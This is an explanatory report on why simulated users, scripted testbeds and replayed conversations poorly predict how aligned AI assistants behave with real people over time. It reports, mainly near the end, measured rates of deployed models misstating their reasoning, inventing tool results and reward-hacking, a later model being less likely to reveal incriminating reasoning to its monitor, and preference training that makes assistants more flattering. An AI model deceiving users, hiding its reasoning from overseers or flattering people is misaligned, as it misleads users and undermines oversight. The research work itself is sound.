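# Limits of Synthetic Testbeds for AI Alignment: Real Users, Changing Preferences and Longitudinal Field Studies

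## What is a synthetic testbed, and what does it hold fixed?

An alignment method is a training or control technique meant to make an AI system act as its users or developers intend. These systems are mostly chat assistants built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers often get evidence that a new method works from a synthetic testbed, a test in which the user, the feedback or the surroundings are scripted or generated rather than observed. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that this is normal practice in research on fitting assistants to individual users. Developers also need the result to hold for people, settings and times outside the test, and the extent to which it does is called its external validity.

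Researchers do not all define their terms the same way. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that "alignment" alone has many definitions. The table defines the other terms in the senses that matter for testing.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated user | A program, usually a language model, that plays the human side of a conversation |
| Sim-to-real gap | The difference between results with simulated users and results with real people |
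| Replay | A test that takes recorded real conversations and has a new model write the next reply |
| Preference drift | Change over time in what a person wants or approves of, whatever its cause |
| Induced preference change | Preference drift that the AI system itself causes |
| Closed loop | A setting in which the system's behaviour changes the user, whose changed behaviour then affects the system |
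| Continuous learning | Updating a deployed system, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its stored memory, from its ongoing use |
| Field study | A study of people using a system for their own purposes in their usual setting |
| Longitudinal study | A study that measures the same people repeatedly over time |
| Randomised controlled trial (RCT) | An experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition |

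### Learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers start with a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on example answers written by people. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one recorded comparison, the prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater chose that reply.

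From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score, *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores. The training penalises the assistant for moving far from the model it started as, because it can otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

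In the standard formula, a reply's score depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the person wanted last month or will want next month. Many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the score does not reflect how a reply affects what the person asks later. This is a reasonable simplification for training, but a test that makes the same simplification cannot catch the errors it causes.

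### The five pieces of a testbed

A synthetic testbed has tasks, a user, a judge, a version of the model and a span of time. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a clear example at Amazon for *PB-GRPO*. They trained an assistant to work out what a person wants without being told, such as whether someone in distress wants advice or a listener. They used conversations with 128 invented characters for training and tested the assistant on 100 others.

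Designers write the tasks in advance. One invented character is Yining Luo, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin, and the task is to respond well when she says she feels worn out. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, each task consists of a customer's goal, a database and the company's rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 165 of these tasks, covering flights and retail orders. Outside a test, people arrive with several errands at once, some with no clear end point, and the larger goals behind those errands change over months.

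The user is a language model given a persona, a written character sketch. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the simulator has a card, hidden from the assistant, with the persona and the facts it may disclose. A simulated user like Yining reacts to the assistant. She opens up if it listens, but withdraws and gives shorter answers if it offers advice straight away. But she wants the same thing from her first message to her last, because the designers wrote it down beforehand. A real student might want someone to listen on Monday, and by Thursday want a plan for talking to her father.

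The assistant's performance then has to be scored. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which read the whole conversation along with the user's hidden preference and returned a score between 0 and 1; anything above 0.70 counted as success. The same model had also expanded the character sketches and played the user, and the researchers acknowledge that no human checked the scores. In ordinary use, no correct answer is specified in advance. Users judge the assistant by standards that can change, and often the only evidence of their judgment is whether they come back.

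Testers normally freeze the model version during an evaluation, since otherwise they would not know what they had measured. In most of its domains, *PersonaChatBench* also reuses a saved opening reply from the assistant, so that conversations with different personas all continue from the same point. After release, developers replace models. Between replacements, deployed assistants typically insert information about the user into their own instructions, and that information accumulates. A user's assistant may therefore be rather different after two months.

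Finally, the testbed limits time, since Yining's conversation runs to eight rounds at most. Real use has gaps between sessions, and those gaps help us interpret what a user says. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. In one conversation, this may be curiosity about the subject, but over ten weekly sessions it may be a condition getting worse, even though the amount of text is much the same.

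### Ten turns and three months

Suppose a developer trains an assistant in this way and tests it for ten turns with a persona like Yining. By the third turn the assistant has stopped offering advice, and the judge gives it a score of 0.9. A real student with the same complaint then uses it for three months. The ten-turn score cannot measure any of the following.

- The student may like the assistant at first because it is new, and later get more out of it because she has learned how to phrase things. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) calls these the novelty effect and user adaptation. A persona has neither, since every conversation is its first.
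- Her preferences may drift. In week five her father apologises, she starts applying for internships, and now she wants blunt criticism of her portfolio. The assistant has learned that she dislikes advice, and the better it learned this the worse it now serves her.
- The assistant may itself change what she wants. Weeks of sympathy could leave her less willing to hear a friend's franker view, so she rewards more sympathy and gets more of it. This is a closed loop, and her ratings might rise the whole time. The possibility is not idle: Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, traits that people reward in a short test and that may harm them over a longer period.
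- Harm can build up from replies that are each harmless. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call such behaviour compositional, and a single exchange shows nothing of it.
- Her life outside the chat window does not appear in the transcript. Whether she finishes her project or speaks to her father is a fact about her, and a judge that reads only text can at best guess at it.
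- The developer may swap the model in week eight, or the assistant's memory may fill up with things that are no longer true.
- She may give up in week two. A simulated user can end a conversation, but in a test made of one conversation nobody can fail to return.

Wang and colleagues' assistant succeeded in 64% of conversations with test characters it had not met in training, compared with 55% for the same assistant trained with a standard algorithm. This is good evidence that the method generalises to new characters generated the same way, but it is little evidence of how the assistant would do with real people, and the researchers list a comparison with human judgements as future work. The advantage over the standard algorithm may well carry over to real users, but there is much less reason to expect the same 64% success rate. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which studies assistants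 that offer help unprompted, likewise treats its simulations as evidence of how the method behaves and not as estimates of benefit to real users.

### Kinds of test

A static benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a way to grade each reply. Most safety evaluations still have roughly this form, according to reviews cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. A simulated conversation adds a partner who responds. Replay is much more realistic because it uses real people's messages, but those people were answering an older model, so their messages cannot react to the new model's replies. In a laboratory experiment, researchers recruit people and set the conditions, while in a field study people use the model for their own purposes.

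Both automated tests and tests with people can be static or interactive. As Ibrahim and colleagues observe, an automated test with an adaptive simulated user is interactive, while a test in which a panel of people grades single replies is static. A test can also involve real people without lasting long. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models about subjects of their own choosing, in an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. Zhou and colleagues' experiment was also short. They recruited 451 people to take the simulator's place in τ-bench and play customers with assigned errands, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A long test does not require human participants, since a programmer can run a simulated user through a hundred sessions, though most current simulators cover only a few.

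A longitudinal study is not always a field study. For example, an RCT may bring people back every day for four weeks to talk about topics the researchers chose. A field study may cover only one week's conversations, with nobody appearing twice, so it isn't always longitudinal either.

The label "field" needs checking, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used it for what the table above defines as a laboratory experiment with a realistic task. In a NIST pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications for three levels of testing, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes the field level as a study of how people engage with AI in regular use. But the instructions, which NIST (2025) printed with the results, asked testers to suppose that they wanted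 to plan upcoming travel or a meal, or to read about a television series without spoilers.

The pilot is still useful because it tested the same applications in different ways. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.30 with pre-written prompts and 2.80 with field testers. A travel planner showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.72 with pre-written prompts and 2.36 with field testers. The meal prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few cooks would make and which may explain some of the difference. Two applications are too few to generalize from, but the results are evidence against assuming that scripted tests err by a constant amount in a known direction. NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type in September 2026.

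### Why developers simulate

Researchers have good reasons to use simulation, because studies with real people are expensive and slow. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, which for 530 people and 52 minutes comes to about £5,500 before fees and staff. A weekly session of that length for three months would cost about £72,000 in pay if everybody stayed, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results were ready. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) instead used a language model to hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants, and a developer can repeat such a test after every change to the system. Training needs even more conversations. Wang and colleagues ran their method for up to 400 rounds of adjustment, each of which required newly scored dialogues.

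Simulation also lets a tester give two versions of an assistant the same persona and the same opening line. Any later difference comes from the assistants or from chance, which repetition averages out. People can't provide this comparison, because someone who has told one assistant about her father, for example, is repeating herself when she tells the second.

The most serious reason to use simulated users is the safety of participants. A researcher who studied real people to learn whether an assistant deepens delusions or makes lonely teenagers dependent on it would have to expose some of them to that risk. Ibrahim and colleagues see simulation as a promising way to study such cases, especially in vulnerable groups, but warn that simulated users can misrepresent the groups they stand for and flatten the differences within them. Mitchell and colleagues add that a simulator cannot reveal a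 kind of harm absent from its training data, and that more computing power alone will not remove this limit.

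## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users mostly do not behave like real ones, at least when the simulator is a general-purpose language model told to act like a person. Such simulators are more polite, forthcoming and patient than people. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. In some settings, simulators have a fair record of ranking assistants, which is enough to find out which of two is better. They have a poor record of predicting the scores themselves, which a developer needs to estimate how often an assistant will succeed with the public.

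### People in the simulator's place

The most direct check is to replace the simulator with a person and leave the rest of the testbed unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did this with τ-bench's 165 customer-service tasks. Three separate groups of people and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, the AI system that handles the customer's request.

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, but GPT-4o apologised and told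 the agent to add three bags to that booking.

The researchers summarise such differences in a User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
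| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Evaluation | Ratings of the finished conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The human column compares the three groups of people with one another. Their scores fall short of 100 because any two groups differ somewhat, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling.

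The first four parts rest on simple counts. If a simulator shows some behaviour at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of turns and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%, which gives a score of about 7. The counts are rough because they come from word lists and text patterns. For example, the error-reaction score counts every expression of frustration, even when the agent has not just made a mistake.

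Newer models are not reliably better at simulating users. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. One plausible reason is that developers train these models to be clear, complete and patient, as a good assistant should be, and customers often are not.

All this makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". However, a simulator that lowers the agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic. The study also included four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. The agent completed fewer tasks with each of them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble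 following the task instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

Simulators also serve as judges, and here the errors were larger. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, so easier conversations cannot explain the differences in ratings. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), it answered on average 1.11 steps higher than people did, out of a maximum possible difference of two. It also gave much higher ratings than people for whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task was complete.

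The program that checks the database also cannot replace people's judgment. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in 33% of those the program marked as successes. Even the 63.6% measured with people is therefore not the share of customers who thought they got what they wanted.

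### A score that depends on the simulator

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether an agent's score changes when only the simulating model changes. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. It succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake a nine-point difference between simulators for an improvement in the agent. The researchers could not rule out that some of the difference came from τ-bench appearing in the newer simulators' training data.

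They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and had each complete four tasks from a set of 18. To measure how well simulated success matched human success, they sorted the tasks by difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty *i*, *sᵢ* is its rate with the simulator, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that difficulty. Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same formula for the outcome part of their index. The following example uses invented numbers.

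| Tasks | Share of attempts | Success with people | Success with simulator | Difference | Share × difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0.3 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 45% | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 12 points, even though the average success rate is 54% with both people and the simulator. The simulator underestimates success on hard tasks and overestimates it on medium ones, and these errors cancel out in the average.

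Because differences in the formula can't cancel, chance alone produces some calibration error. When Zhou and colleagues compared their groups of people with one another, the error was still 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of their worst simulators by overall index (60.3), also had an error of 8.1. At each level of task difficulty, the agent succeeded about as often with this simulator as with people, although the simulator sounded little like them.

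Seshadri and colleagues' results by group were as follows. The simulated success rate on the same 18 tasks was 50%.

| Group | Age | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| | 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| | 55+ | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| | 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
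| | 55+ | 20.5 | 33.4% |
| India | 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, although the African American group at that age had only 22 members. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. A developer who had only the simulated success rate of 50% would have had an accurate estimate for the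 Standard American English speakers but would have overestimated the rate for the African American Vernacular English speakers by about 11 percentage points.

### How hard were the hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. The underestimate is partly an artefact of how they defined difficulty.

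The researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and picked three from each of the six possible results. But a task can fail all five times through bad luck. One that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so. Because of regression to the mean, tasks chosen because they went badly will tend to go better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer.

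A rough estimate of this effect assumes that, before the five runs, every true success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (*k* + 1)/7. For the hardest tasks, with no successes, this is 1/7, or 14%, instead of the recorded 0%. Nearly half of the 31-point gap on hard tasks could therefore be due to chance in how the tasks were selected. The share would be larger if few retail tasks are truly hard for this agent, which is possible since it completes about two-thirds of them overall. It would be smaller if, on most tasks, the agent either always succeeds or always fails.

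The finding on moderate tasks is more robust. Three successes in five imply an expected true rate of 4/7, or 57%, still far above the 39.0% measured with people, although this difficulty level contains only three tasks. The dialect gap in success is unaffected because it compares two groups of people, without the simulator.

The researchers also told the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly and ran the 18 tasks five more times, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that the simulator's instructions affect difficulty. However, under the assumption above, chance alone would move about 11 of the 18 tasks even with unchanged instructions. A better design would use one set of runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and a fresh set to measure simulated success. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty levels are less affected by chance because they average each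 task over all the simulators.

### What the two studies agree on

If the hard-task result is discounted, the two studies agree fairly well. Both found that simulated users are too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human turns. Both also found that simulation overstates the agent's success rate on average, though Seshadri and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with 50% success in simulation and 45.2% with US participants. The two studies' success rates with human users, 63.6% and 45.2%, are not comparable, because the second study used an older agent and deliberately chose as many hard tasks as easy ones.

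Seshadri and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated customers fail for different reasons than conversations with real ones. They read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% with real ones, who had more often misunderstood something or left something out. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

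Neither team found a reliable way to fix the simulator by changing its instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 6% for people, and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator a name and a city from the participant's country, which reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of that change is probably due to chance in how the tasks were re-sorted.

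Participants in both studies were acting out tasks they had been assigned, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently. Each study also tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether a simulator would rank two agents in the wrong order.

### Medical advice

In customer service, simulators were off by 5 to 15 points. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. The researchers wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has symptoms and must decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors agreed on the right choice for each scenario, and another panel listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home,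 usually a search engine or a health website.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as these users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

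In the transcripts, the assistant mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. This was well below what it managed alone, because people often described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. Assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were then barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

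The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, so a developer testing with them would have seen some of the problem but missed most of it. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

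The simulated patients were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. For each assistant, the researchers fitted a line that predicts human accuracy in a scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which is essentially no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but a strong relationship is unlikely.

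The experiment took place in the autumn of 2024, and today's models would probably do better on their own. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. A more capable model may ask better questions, but the outcome still depends on what the patient tells it and does with the answer. The experiment also used the simplest kind of simulated patient, a model given a paragraph of instructions. The result is strong evidence against relying on such patients to show that a medical assistant is safe, but weaker evidence against simulators built from records of real patients.

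### Getting the order right

The strongest case for simulated users is in comparing assistants. If a simulator adds ten points to every assistant's score, the ranking is still right, and a small sample of human tests could correct the scores. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between assistants. Suppose assistant A asks for missing details, while assistant B acts on whatever the first message contains. The two may score the same with a simulator that provides every detail in its first message, but B would fail more often with real users.

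*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well simulated users can be used to rank assistants. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models to get help with a math problem or to write a document such as an email or blog post. The participants then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate the same users, and a language model rated the resulting conversations.

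The team compared the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each task, they calculated it across 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of model and mathematical difficulty or document type. A simulator that was given only the task and reasoned before each message reached 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the person it was imitating, with details such as how long their messages were, how they gave feedback and what they already understood, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

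These are useful correlations, but they come with some qualifications.

- They say nothing about whether the scores are right. Spearman's correlation ignores levels by design, and Dou and colleagues also rescaled the human ratings to remove differences between generous and strict raters.
- The language model extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. A developer with a new product has no such conversations yet.
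- Telling a very weak assistant from a good one is easy. For documents, people rated all the assistants similarly except two versions of a model called Phi-3, and those two may account for much of the agreement. When the researchers later used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants on documents, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction. Small differences in that range are a poor reason to choose one over another.

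When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases, so no simulator could predict individual ratings precisely from the assistant and topic alone.

A simulator can also be much better as a judge than as a user. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated users of a conversational search engine, reports that the language model's judgments of which results were relevant agreed with those of human assessors. But its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the passages that a real user's did. This is nearly the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found, probably because judging relevance is a narrower task than judging whether an agent feels human.

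### When the simulator is also the trainer

Simulated users are least trustworthy when the assistant has trained with them, as is common in research on alignment methods. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on messages that real people wrote in WildChat, a collection of recorded conversations with OpenAI's models.

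The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored steadily higher in conversations with it. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulator 58.1% of the time. The role-playing simulator's scores therefore didn't even rank the assistants correctly, since they showed an improvement that people could not detect. An assistant can learn to exploit quirks of its simulator, just as it can exploit mistakes in a reward model.

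In the same experiment, the assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time on WildBench, an automated test based on real recorded conversations. The trained assistant also won in the human evaluation, but its win rate there was ten points lower.

The Amazon assistant from the previous section was both trained and tested with characters played by language models, so these findings make a comparison with real people more important. Suh and colleagues suggest a cheaper first check: testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. Their assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the WildChat-based simulator, while the assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulator also did well with the role-playing ones.

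### Building more faithful simulators

If instructions alone are not enough, simulators can be built from records of real people. RealUserSim, by Zhu and colleagues, does this without further training. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a language model reads a real user's WildChat conversations and writes a structured profile of how that person behaves, which a general-purpose model then follows. The simulated users are only as varied as the people in WildChat, which matters if the product is for people who rarely appear there.

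Simulated users generally don't capture the full variety of real users' behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real behaviours and produced others that real users do not show. Combining two simulators with complementary weaknesses reduced the gap but did not close it.

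A simulator built from past conversations has another problem: those conversations were with older assistants, and the point of a test is usually to try a new one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes how researchers at Google checked for this. Participants shopped for clothes with one of two assistants, without knowing that there were two. One was helpful, and the other was designed to misread keywords and search badly. The researchers then built simulators from conversations with the helpful assistant and tested them with the bad one, to see whether they would show the same annoyance as people had.

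When the assistant was bad, a simulator given only instructions stayed polite and patient. A second simulator consulted similar human conversations before each message, and a third was trained on the transcripts. Both showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, even though neither had encountered a bad assistant before. This is encouraging for testing new alignment methods, because the simulators' reactions were not limited to what they had seen.

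A separate program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still identified nearly all of the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar. This may matter less than it seems, because in SimulatorArena, copying a person's writing style alone did little to bring the simulator's ratings closer to human ones, while copying how they interacted helped a good deal in mathematics tutoring. For testing, a simulated customer who gets annoyed when a real one would is probably more useful than one who only imitates typing errors.

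It is also unclear whether one simulator can serve every purpose. UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat messages in much the same way as the simulator Suh and colleagues successfully used to train an assistant, yet it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, where it had to follow detailed instructions about a customer's order. Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant. All the comparisons with people described here also cover only a single session, and Dou and colleagues leave repeated sessions to future work.

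## Does replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Replay predicts some of a new model's behaviour fairly well. In tests at OpenAI, it usually showed whether a type of misbehaviour would become much more or less common, and its estimates of the rate were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. However, a few estimates were off by far more, and its estimates for the newest model tested were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Replay uses messages from real people, but it doesn't capture how they would respond to the new model.

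### How the forecast works

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the following steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of those to track.
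4. Have another language model grade every reply for each misbehaviour on the list, and freeze the results as forecasts. If it flags 20 out of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns.
5. After release, have the same grader check a sample of the new model's real replies, and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that write out their reasoning (the "chain of thought") before they reply. Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven were harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The sample left out business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached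 files, so the rates may not hold for those.

A forecast counts as correct if it matches what the grader finds in real traffic. If the grader misses something both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. This problem matters most for deception, which the grader often detects by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

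### Getting the direction right

OpenAI already had a test for harmful content, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real conversations that earlier models handled badly. These conversations show how a model performs on difficult prompts, but they are not typical of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared the test with replay on nine categories of harmful content across three releases, or 27 combinations. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

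Replay's advantage is a little less impressive in detail. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

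A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more practical to ask how far to trust replay when it forecasts a large change. By the published rates, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those. Its forecasts of the size of the change were less reliable. For example, replay forecast that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80% with GPT-5.2, but they fell by about 10%.

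Replay predicts the direction of a change better than its size partly because it compares two simulated rates, one for each model. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 turns, while the real rate was 56.0. An error like this has little effect on the comparison if it affects both models equally.

### No better than assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. This takes no extra work, and for GPT-5.4 replay was no more accurate overall. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 turns that Williams and colleagues report.

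| Misbehaviour | Forecast from replay | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
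| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

To compare the two forecasts, the researchers gave each one a penalty in every category:

penalty = −[*k* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *k* is the observed rate. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal and grows quickly when a forecast is far too low. Replay had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. If neither forecast were better, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about 66% of the time.

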